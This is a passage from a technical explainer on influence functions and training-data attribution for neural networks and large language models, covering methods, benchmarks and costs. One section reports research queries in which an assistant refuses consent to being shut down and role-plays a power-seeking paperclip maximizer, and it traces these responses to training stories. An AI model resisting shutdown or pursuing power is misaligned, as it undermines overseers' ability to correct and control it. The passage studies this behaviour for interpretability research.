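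To measure each source of mismatch, they deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the networks' outputs under a series of objectives, each adding one of these features. All five sources were small in logistic regression. In neural networks, the starting point, the damping and the incomplete training accounted for most of the mismatch, and the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Incomplete training mattered most for a small language model.

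The four-number model shows how incomplete training distorts the comparison. If training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops at 3, before reaching the mean of 4, continuing without the 10 lowers the parameter to 2, an apparent effect of −1. But continuing with all four numbers would have raised it to 4, so removing the 10 actually lowers the end point by 2. Bae and colleagues are surely right to regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance.

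### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues wrote down an objective for which the stopped parameters are already the best ones. They call its solution the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and $y_i(\theta)$ the network's output on training example $i$. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$, the response is

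$$\theta^{\text{PBRF}}_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right].$$

The term $D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*. It takes the loss on example $i$ as a function $\ell_i$ of the output, and measures how far that loss rises above its tangent line at the old output:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

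For the loss $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, this is $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, with the model's own prediction $y^s$ in place of the training label $t$. The response function therefore describes a model that changes its loss on $z$ while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were. As before, $\epsilon=-1/n$ corresponds to removing $z$.

At $\epsilon=0$ the minimum is $\theta^s$, whether or not training had finished. The curvature there is the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$ plus the damping, so the derivative is

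$$-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

This is the damped formula that people already used. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as the exact influence for a different object, rather than an approximation. In the example that stopped at 3, with no damping, removing the 10 moves the value to about 0.67, while the influence estimate is 1.25. The remaining gap is linearization error, because removing one of four examples is a large change.

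Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates on MNIST with the change in test loss from three kinds of removal. The table gives rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the beginning | Continuing from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
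| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues found even lower correlations with retraining than Basu and colleagues did, partly, I suspect, because Bae's group removed random images instead of the highest-scoring ones. The two groups also disagree about depth, which had no strong effect on any of the five sources of mismatch in Bae's experiments. Their results on width are easier to reconcile because, although wider networks had less linearization error, that error was already a small part of the mismatch.

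If this account is right, an influence score estimates how the output would change if the model did worse on a training example while otherwise staying nearly the same. That is useful for finding mislabeled data, which doesn't require the exact result of retraining. It is weaker evidence that the model would have behaved differently had it never seen the example. The PBRF builds in the influence formula's assumptions, so agreement with it shows that the calculation is accurate but doesn't test the claim about retraining. Researchers have still adopted this interpretation, including for language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

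### One example against the noise of training

Retraining is itself noisy because the initial parameters and the order of the data vary at random between runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict how the distribution of trained models shifts when the data change. They describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy but not broken. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution only slightly, so detecting the shift takes many runs.

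Suppose removing one training example raises the average test loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two averages of $R$ runs each then has a standard error of $0.05\sqrt{2/R}$. We need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to bring this down to half the effect. If we remove 100 such examples together and their effects add up to 0.1, we need only two runs with them and two without to reach the same ratio.

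Groups are worth testing because the effect of removing a larger group is easier to detect above the noise. Koh and colleagues found that summed scores ranked large constructed groups nearly correctly, and they also tested groups that arise naturally. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, which was labeled by automatic rules, a rule's influence depended on how many examples it had labeled but not on how accurate it was. In a set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, a worker's influence was unrelated to the number of examples contributed. But these models were all logistic regressions, which have a single minimum, so the results didn't depend on the starting point. In a neural network, Bae and colleagues found that removing more data widened the gap between runs from different starting points and sharply increased the linearization error, which makes the effect of removing a larger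 group harder to predict with a linear formula.

The average can also miss part of the effect. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A score for the average effect would rank that point low.

### The linear datamodeling score

The usual yardstick is now the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which tests many random groups at once. For a given test example, the procedure is:

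1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train on each subset and record the output on the test example, usually averaged over several runs.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples it contains.
4. Take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

Researchers then average the result over many test examples.

Take 1, 2, 3 and 10 once more, with a test value of 3. The trained parameter is 4, and the influence scores of the four numbers are 3, 2, 1 and −6. There are six ways to keep two of them:

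| Numbers kept | Sum of scores | Refitted mean | Test loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 10 | −3 | 5.5 | 3.125 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 10 | −4 | 6.0 | 4.500 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 10 | −5 | 6.5 | 6.125 | 6 | 6 |

The LDS is 0.77. The scores are calculated at a mean of 4 and rank every lower mean as better, so they favor keeping the 1 and the 2, even though the mean of those two numbers is below the test value. If we remove only one number at a time, the scores rank all four outcomes correctly and the LDS is 1.

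For deep networks, the procedure takes a lot of compute. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) did 2,000 training runs for CIFAR-10, 20 on each of 100 subsets. When they removed a single example instead, the LDS dropped sharply for every method they tried. They attribute this to noise from retraining and cite earlier experiments that encountered the same noise, including those in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023).

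The LDS depends only on order, so a method can score well and still be wrong about the size of every effect. Because random subsets contain a mix of examples, the LDS also doesn't directly test whether the top ten examples on a list are the right ten. And it favors methods whose scores add up, regardless of how examples interact. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) trains for this. It learns small changes to a model's activations that imitate training on different subsets, with a penalty when the effects of those changes don't add up, and then calculates a score for each example. The method had the highest LDS in their tests on language model pretraining. That is a real result, but the LDS is a less independent test of a method trained toward it.

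### Differentiating through the training run

The influence formula uses only the final parameters. *Unrolled differentiation* follows the training run itself. Give example $z$ weight $1+\epsilon$ in every update that uses it, so that $\epsilon=-1$ removes it. Each such update nudges the parameters a little, and every later update passes the nudge on in altered form. With plain gradient descent, the effect on the final parameters is

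$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}=-\sum_{k:\,z\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples per update, $H_k$ is the Hessian on the examples used at step $k$, and $\eta_k$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.1, a nudge in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by a tenth at each step, and after 50 steps 0.5% of it is left. In a direction with curvature 0.01, 95% is left. The result therefore depends on when the model saw the example and how long training continued afterward, and the ordinary formula doesn't account for either.

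Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step. SOURCE, the method of Bae, Lin and colleagues, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. Over $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, a direction with curvature $\sigma$ then contributes in proportion to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

For large $\sigma$ this is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the influence formula. For very small $\sigma$ it levels off at $\eta K$, because training ends before the parameters can move further. It behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, so the length of training gives a value for the damping, which people otherwise choose by hand. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, that value is 0.1.

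In experiments by Bae, Lin and colleagues, SOURCE used six saved copies of the model and took about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation of the Hessian. On models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, it had a higher LDS than influence functions and the other methods when each used a single training run. When scores were averaged over ten models, SOURCE still had the highest LDS in every case except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearest where the ordinary formula is least justified, such as in networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, or trained on one dataset and then another, as language models often are. For each of 100 test examples, they also removed the training examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing the examples SOURCE selected turned more correct predictions into errors than removing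 those the other methods selected.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. Its algorithm saves some of the training states, recomputes the rest as needed, and works backward through the run, adding up how the weight of each example affected the final output. It also fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so it can estimate how this particular model would have turned out with different data, without any randomness from training.

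For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. It also predicted the size of the change in loss, which the others missed by orders of magnitude. The comparison somewhat disadvantages those methods, because they estimate the average over runs and the test measures a single run. Still, MAGIC is also a first-order estimate, and it predicts the effect of removing 1% of the data almost perfectly. The older scores must therefore fail at that scale mainly because they use the wrong slope, rather than because they rely on a linear approximation.

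MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the two rival methods take 20 to 100 times longer. But their computation stays roughly the same as test examples are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so a thousand test examples would take as much computation as training the model 3,000 to 5,000 times. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as the share of training data removed grows toward 20%. And it works only if small changes in the data weights have smooth effects, which isn't the case with many standard training recipes. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the data from those steps get no score.

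Unrolling also helps explain when the ordinary influence formula should work. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles into a local minimum, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof needs further technical conditions, but the loss doesn't have to be convex. In a small regression network, the predictions from the two methods reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, but training of large models usually stops well before that point.

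In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the errors that remain in practical unrolling by removing an example from a single update, replaying the rest of the run, and comparing the result with the prediction. The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong training algorithm. Several methods use the equations of plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, which carries over part of earlier steps and scales the step for each parameter separately. With the right equations, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. MAGIC can differentiate through an algorithm like AdamW directly, and SOURCE has a version for it.

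Most of the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of how the parameters change. This error grows with the learning rate, because each step is larger, and with the number of steps after the removal, because the errors accumulate. At the highest learning rate tested for Llama, the corrected method reached only 0.28. Rounding and other hardware effects were small by comparison. Within a run, the rankings were most accurate for examples used near the end, and examples from early in a long run are the hardest to score.

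## Influence functions on a 52-billion-parameter language model

Before 2023, the largest networks on which researchers had computed influence functions were image models with about 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had to reduce the computation needed for two tasks. The first was computing a product with the inverse Hessian, usually done by stochastic estimation, which can take thousands of steps and starts again for every query. The second was finding the most influential text, which required a gradient for each candidate passage in the training data.

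Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and $f$ was the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Many completions came from a conversational assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned from a larger model, but the scores cover only pretraining data and pretrained models. The scores can therefore help explain how a model became able to give a response before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave it. Grosse and colleagues were also unsure how far their conclusions apply to the larger model from which the assistant was fine-tuned. They expect fine-tuning to be harder to analyze, because its result depends heavily on the path training takes from the pretrained parameters, and influence functions ignore that path.

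### How EK-FAC approximates the Hessian

These models are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers let each token use information from the tokens before it, and *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) layers process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP layers, which hold most of the parameters. An MLP layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that matrix has about 17 million weights. The Hessian for these weights has a row and a column for each one, so it has about 280 trillion entries.

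EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) first treats each weight matrix separately, setting to zero every Hessian entry that links weights in different matrices.

It then approximates the remaining curvature by a product of two much smaller matrices. Let $a_j$ be the value of input $j$ and $g_i$ the gradient with respect to output $i$. The gradient for the weight connecting them is $g_i a_j$. For these models, each entry of the Gauss–Newton Hessian is the average product of two such gradients, provided that we draw the next token from the model's own predictions instead of the training text. EK-FAC splits this average in two:

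$$\mathbb{E}[\,g_i a_j\; g_k a_l\,]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[\,a_j a_l\,]\;\mathbb{E}[\,g_i g_k\,].$$

The first factor comes from a matrix $A$ of input covariances, and the second from a matrix $S$ of output-gradient covariances. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so two matrices with about 17 million entries each replace one with about 280 trillion entries.

The split would be exact if the inputs were independent of the output gradients, but they usually aren't. Suppose a layer has a single weight. Half the time its input is 1 and its output gradient is 3, and the other half its input is 3 and its output gradient is 1. The weight's gradient is 3 in both cases, so the true curvature is 9. But the squared input and the squared output gradient each average 5, so the split gives 5 × 5 = 25.

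To reduce this error, EK-FAC finds the *eigenvectors* of $A$ and $S$, the directions that each matrix stretches without turning. Pairing every eigenvector of $A$ with every eigenvector of $S$ gives about 17 million directions in the space of weights. Under the product approximation, the curvature along each direction is the product of the two eigenvectors' eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces these products with the average squared gradient along each direction. In the example with one weight, this restores the value of 9.

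The last step is to invert with damping. Let $V$ be the query's gradient, arranged as a matrix, let $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors, and let $\Lambda$ be the table of corrected curvatures. Then

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}V\;\approx\;Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^\top,$$

where the division is entry by entry. In words, we rotate the gradient into the new directions, divide by the curvature plus the damping, and rotate back. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. The eigenvectors need one expensive calculation per model, after which a new query takes only a few matrix multiplications.

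A passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and those tokens are related. Grosse and colleagues treated the tokens as independent when computing the two covariance matrices, but used the full sums to compute the corrected curvatures. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split each covariance matrix into two blocks to save memory. This split reduced accuracy only slightly in the 810-million-parameter model.

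Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function, which influence scores approximate instead of the effect of retraining. On small regression and image tasks, and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC agreed with this function about as well as stochastic estimation did, and for several queries it was orders of magnitude faster. Both did better than *gradient similarity*, which takes less compute because it compares the gradients of two examples and ignores the Hessian. For a query about inflation, 36 of the top 50 passages from EK-FAC contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 from gradient similarity. The Hessian therefore seems worth approximating. But they did not run the check on models larger than 810 million parameters, and they leave open how well the response function describes real training.

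Leaving out the attention layers may also hide some influence. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this on a tiny model with about 1.6 million parameters in the two kinds of layer. Without attention, EK-FAC's accuracy score fell from 0.61 to 0.52. The paper also reports that attention accounts for 14.5% of the total influence, but this figure matches the relative drop in accuracy, so it is probably the same measurement in another form. A loss of that size seems tolerable, though it could be larger or smaller in a model thousands of times bigger.

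### Searching the training text

Computing a gradient for every passage in the pretraining data would take as much compute as pretraining, and a separate search for each query would repeat that computation. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the compute needed.

The first was a keyword filter called TF-IDF, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. The researchers computed influence only for the top 10,000 passages. The filter is good at finding copied text, but it discards passages that express the same idea in different words. It can also make two queries look as if they depend on different data when only their keywords differ.

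The second was *query batching*. They took an unfiltered sample of the training data, computed each passage's gradient once, and compared it with many queries at once. To fit hundreds of query gradients in memory, they compressed each one, with negligible effect on the scores. Most of their results come from scans of at least 10 million 512-token passages, or about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that for most queries, 5 million passages would be enough to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. They still expect to have missed some passages with higher scores, because the scans covered only a fraction of the data.

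Grosse and colleagues filtered the published examples one more time, because some high-scoring passages owed nearly all their influence to one or two tokens and often looked irrelevant. For each passage, they divided the square root of the sum of squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values, and marked the passage as spurious if the result exceeded 2/3. Two equally influential tokens give 0.71 and three give 0.58, so the rule marks only extreme cases. They usually show the highest-scoring unmarked passage, and occasionally a lower one. They don't know whether the marked passages reflect errors or real influence, but leaving them out makes the examples look more sensible than the raw rankings.

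### How concentrated the influence is

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, the highest scores fitted a *power law* for six of eight queries, so very high scores were rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict.

Even so, no single passage contributed much. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of the passage would make the completion about 2.7 times as likely. No passage scored above 1 for any of the eight queries, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A completion several sentences long must therefore depend on many passages. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, concludes that the model doesn't seem to recite individual training examples.

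To check that their method could detect copying, Grosse and colleagues ran six famous quotations as queries. The top passages always contained the quotation, at every model size. The best match scored 0.45 for part of the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. Scores can be this low because a passage that the model already predicts well has a small gradient. A low score therefore doesn't rule out copying, and the text of the top passages is better evidence than their scores.

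### What changes with model size

In most of the published examples, the most influential training passages for the smallest model share words with the query, while those for the largest model share its theme. In one query, a user with an invented illness asks for false information, and the assistant replies that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 50 passages all contain words from the query, such as "Nickelback". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top 50 are political satire, fake news and parodies. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model's example is a legal text about elevator clips, and the largest model's examples contain worked calculations.

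*Under the Influence* (2026) cites the study as evidence that influence functions find more abstract structures at larger scale, and reports a similar pattern for reflexive pronouns in much smaller models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites it for the finding that influential text shares fewer words with the query in larger models. Both descriptions are fair, but the full rankings follow this trend less consistently than the examples do. Crowdworkers described the top six passages for seven queries in three of the models, and the table summarizes five of those queries.

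| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for 50 minutes of babysitting | German politics; program code | Calculations about games, tuition and recipes; a cryptocurrency app | Word problems in four of six |
| Completing a disguised binary search program | Some code; travel and medicine pages | Some code; electric cars | Code in all six, including a binary search |
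| An AI refusing to trade safety for helpfulness | "Race to the bottom" in two; religion and politics | Uses of AI; herpes; baby monitors | Risks and goals of AI in three; a story about a slug |
| A bullet fired without gravity or air | Physics or bullets in all six | Rowing machines; Bitcoin | Physics in five; photography |
| The first US president | Washington in four of six | Roman kings; airlines; television | Washington in two of six; *Doctor Who* |

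At 810 million parameters, the influential passages share surface features with some complex queries and appear irrelevant to others. At 6.4 billion, many are still only loosely related to the query, or unrelated. At 52 billion, there is good evidence of abstraction for arithmetic, code and questions about AI, although each list of influential passages still contains some odd ones. The crowdworkers did not review the 22-billion-parameter model, so there is less evidence at that size.

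The trend does not hold for every query. The smallest model's passages about the bullet look at least as relevant as the largest model's, and its passages about the first president mention Washington twice as often. For that query, the largest model's top scores were all below 0.015, so their order may be mostly noise. Researchers later examined this weakness more directly by testing factual recall.

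The crowdworkers' judgments probably overstate relevance, because they were told that the passages may have influenced a chatbot and that some connections might be subtle. One worker linked the babysitting problem to the dollar signs in computer code. Some influence scores are also implausible. The passage about German politics scored 9.9 for the babysitting problem, which would mean that one extra copy in the training data makes the completion about 20,000 times as likely. This is almost certainly an approximation error.

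Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence carries across languages. For two queries, one about being shut down and one about the composition of water, they took each model's top ten English passages and translated the query into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. This suggests that larger models share more between languages. However, the passages were selected separately for each model, and for the shutdown query, the smallest model's passages mostly just shared words with the query, an overlap that translation would largely remove. The result is therefore not entirely independent of the trend toward abstraction.

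### The shutdown query and role-play

In the shutdown query, the study's best-known example, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages contained phrases such as "continue existing", in texts about the Anglican Church in the American colonies and an Israeli coalition government.

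In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew is about to leave behind Hal, a computer that seems lonely. Three others in the top ten also featured talking machines, including a home assistant that won't unlock the front door. Two were about survival: a man dying of thirst in a desert, and aliens deciding whether to let humanity live. Another was about consent to donating bone marrow. The remaining three had no obvious connection: a conversation between geometric shapes, a critique of an intelligence report, and a dispute over an unpaid truck.

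In two other queries, the assistant played a power-seeking AI. In one it described its goals, and in the other it planned to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal regardless of the harm it causes. The most influential passages for the largest model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. For the paperclip query, the example passage for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

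Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating behavior described in its training data, at a fairly abstract level, rather than planning to preserve itself. They call this weak evidence against planning. The method is much better at finding a story that resembles the response than at detecting a general skill. If a model had learned to plan from many examples, each would have had little influence and none would have reached the top of the list.

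### Which layers carry the influence

Because EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately, a passage's influence score is the sum of contributions from each layer. Averaged over 50 queries, the influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly across the layers, but individual queries differed. For famous quotations and simple facts, most of the influence was in the upper layers, while for arithmetic, code and translation, most was in the middle layers. For role-play, it was mainly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest layers.

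Grosse and colleagues then ranked passages by their influence computed in one third of the layers at a time. For the query about the AI's goals, a text on business organizations that must "survive and thrive", a phrase from the completion, ranked highly in the upper third. An article that mentions "superintelligent" video ranked highly in the lower third, and an essay on why a machine with a goal would resist being switched off ranked highly in the middle third. Computing influence only in the last layer, as Koh and Liang and many others did to save time, would probably miss passages like that essay.

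### Reversing the order of phrases

For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before naming Washington. To test whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote artificial training sentences about it. They didn't need to train the model on these sentences because the formula can score any text.

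Reworded sentences kept a high score as long as the name came after the description, but the score dropped sharply when the name came first. Removing the description from the reversed sentence didn't change the score further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The model would apparently learn from the reversed sentence to produce the name, but not to connect it with the office. Tests with an invented fact about a chemical substance gave the same result.

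The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 passages had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the two languages reduced influence at least tenfold. In the example they print, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English contributed little when it came second.

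They suggest this happens because the model's lower layers represent text it has already read, while its upper layers form its predictions. Training on a sentence that begins with Washington's name would therefore mainly change how the model reads the name, but a question about the first president requires the model to predict the name. The layers don't share weights, so an update to the lower layers doesn't directly change the upper ones.

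The Gauss–Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, so it can't represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real training might generalize across word order in a way that influence functions don't capture.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this by training models. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on invented facts about people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The model gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts containing the description when the description had come before the name in training, but for 0.0% when the name had come first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Smaller models failed in the same way. The prediction held, although these were different models and the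 training was fine-tuning instead of pretraining. No other finding of the Anthropic study has come as close to being tested by retraining.

Changing the training can avoid the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. The models could answer reversed questions only when training required them to predict the entity named first in the original sentence. Even then, they seemed to store the two directions separately, which fits the idea that a model learns to read a name separately from learning to predict it.

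## What influence scores cost and how the cost is cut

An influence score combines a query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and a training example's gradient. For a large training set, fitting an approximation of the Hessian and computing a gradient for every training example take a lot of compute, and keeping those gradients for later queries takes a lot of storage.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed these steps on a single H200 GPU. For GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters and 233,000 training texts, EK-FAC took 7 hours to fit. Scoring one batch of queries then took 20 hours, because EK-FAC recomputes every training gradient for each batch. For Olmo3-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned on 2.2 million examples, computing and storing compressed gradients took about 68 hours, while fitting the curvature to them took under 14 minutes.

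Storing uncompressed gradients is impractical. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each gradient takes 16 GB and a million examples would need 16 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces it to 8 kilobytes, or about 8 GB for the million examples. In practice, researchers store more than that because accuracy falls as compression increases. One method that Li and colleagues tested on Olmo3-7B stored 0.75 MiB per example, nearly a hundred times as much.

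### Leaving out the Hessian

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no Hessian. A training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the test loss by roughly $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over several saved copies of the model, $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$:

$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_k)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

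It counts the immediate effect of each step and ignores how later training changes that effect. Gradient similarity takes even less compute because it uses only the final model.

Dropping the Hessian can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (2, 0) has a gradient similarity of 2, and one with gradient (0, 1) has a similarity of 1. Dividing each similarity by the curvature in that example's direction gives influence scores of 0.2 and 10.

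On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues compared scores from the same compressed gradients with and without the curvature. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures agreement with retraining on random subsets, was 0.31 with the curvature and 0.06 without it. Fitting the curvature took only 13 minutes, which is little time for such a large improvement. The difference can be much smaller in fine-tuning. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an LDS of 0.20 for gradient similarity and 0.22 for EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, a gap far smaller than the standard deviation of either score.

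A bad approximation of the inverse Hessian can also give worse results than leaving it out. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, searched for 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 chats. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the inverse Hessian, reached an average precision of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian with a quick formula, reached 0.15.

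Some methods save space without losing accuracy. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stores a layer's inputs and output gradients as separate factors, instead of multiplying them into the full gradient, when that takes less space. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the factors for 512 tokens hold 4.2 million numbers, while the full gradient holds 16.8 million. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller for this layer.

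### Random projection

Park and colleagues' *TRAK* (2023) compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves dot products between gradients. Let $\phi_i$ be the compressed gradient of the model's output on training example $i$, and let the rows of $\Phi$ be these gradients for the whole training set. In the notation of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the score of example $i$ is

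$$\phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The factor $1-p_i$ is the same one that gives badly fitted examples more weight in logistic regression. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian, and with gradients of 4,096 numbers it is small enough to invert directly. TRAK also averages its scores over several models trained on random subsets, which adds the cost of training them.

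For a model with 300 million parameters and gradients compressed to 1,024 numbers, the random matrix would take up over a terabyte, so TRAK generates it in blocks and never stores the whole matrix.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) derives what the compression loses, under simplifying assumptions. Reducing gradients from $d$ numbers to $k$ shrinks an example's influence on itself by a factor of about $k/d$, but shrinks the upper bound on unrelated examples' scores only by $\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping one number in 10,000 would therefore reduce self-influence about 10,000-fold but the bound only 100-fold. If $k$ is too small, influential examples can become indistinguishable from unrelated ones.

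### Low-rank gradients

LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, compresses each layer's gradient separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient is a square table, and LoGra multiplies it by a narrow random matrix on each side, shrinking it to, say, 64 by 64. The two random matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, while a single TRAK-style matrix that compressed the same gradient to 4,096 numbers would have about 69 billion.

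LoGra projects gradients with little computation but still has to store and read the results. In the GPT-2 test, loading gradients from disk took 96% of the query time. LoRIF, Li and colleagues' method, replaces each small table with the product of one column and one row, so a 64 by 64 table needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096. This copies each gradient crudely, but the space saved allows a much larger table, and Li and colleagues found that enlarging the table improved accuracy more than copying it faithfully did.

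Larger tables make the curvature matrix too big. With 150,000 numbers per layer, the matrix would take 90 GB at four bytes per entry. LoRIF keeps only the directions in which the stored gradients vary most and treats the curvature in all other directions as plain damping. Keeping 4,096 directions takes about 2.5 GB.

Retraining Olmo3-7B hundreds of times was impractical, so Li and colleagues used a *tail-patch* test. They trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. It rose by 0.99% for LoRIF and 0.55% for LoGra, and LoRIF used 40% as much storage. On GPT-2 small, tail-patch results correlated with the LDS for the gradient-based methods, which supports using the test as a substitute. However, the test measures whether the examples would help the model now, not whether the model depended on them. LoRIF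 also doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce the gradients.

### Sampling instead of inverting

The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues doesn't use a Hessian or a separate gradient for each training example. It starts from the trained model and repeatedly takes a training step, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back toward their trained values. This produces a cloud of slightly different models. The score of a training example is the covariance, across the cloud, between its loss and the query's loss:

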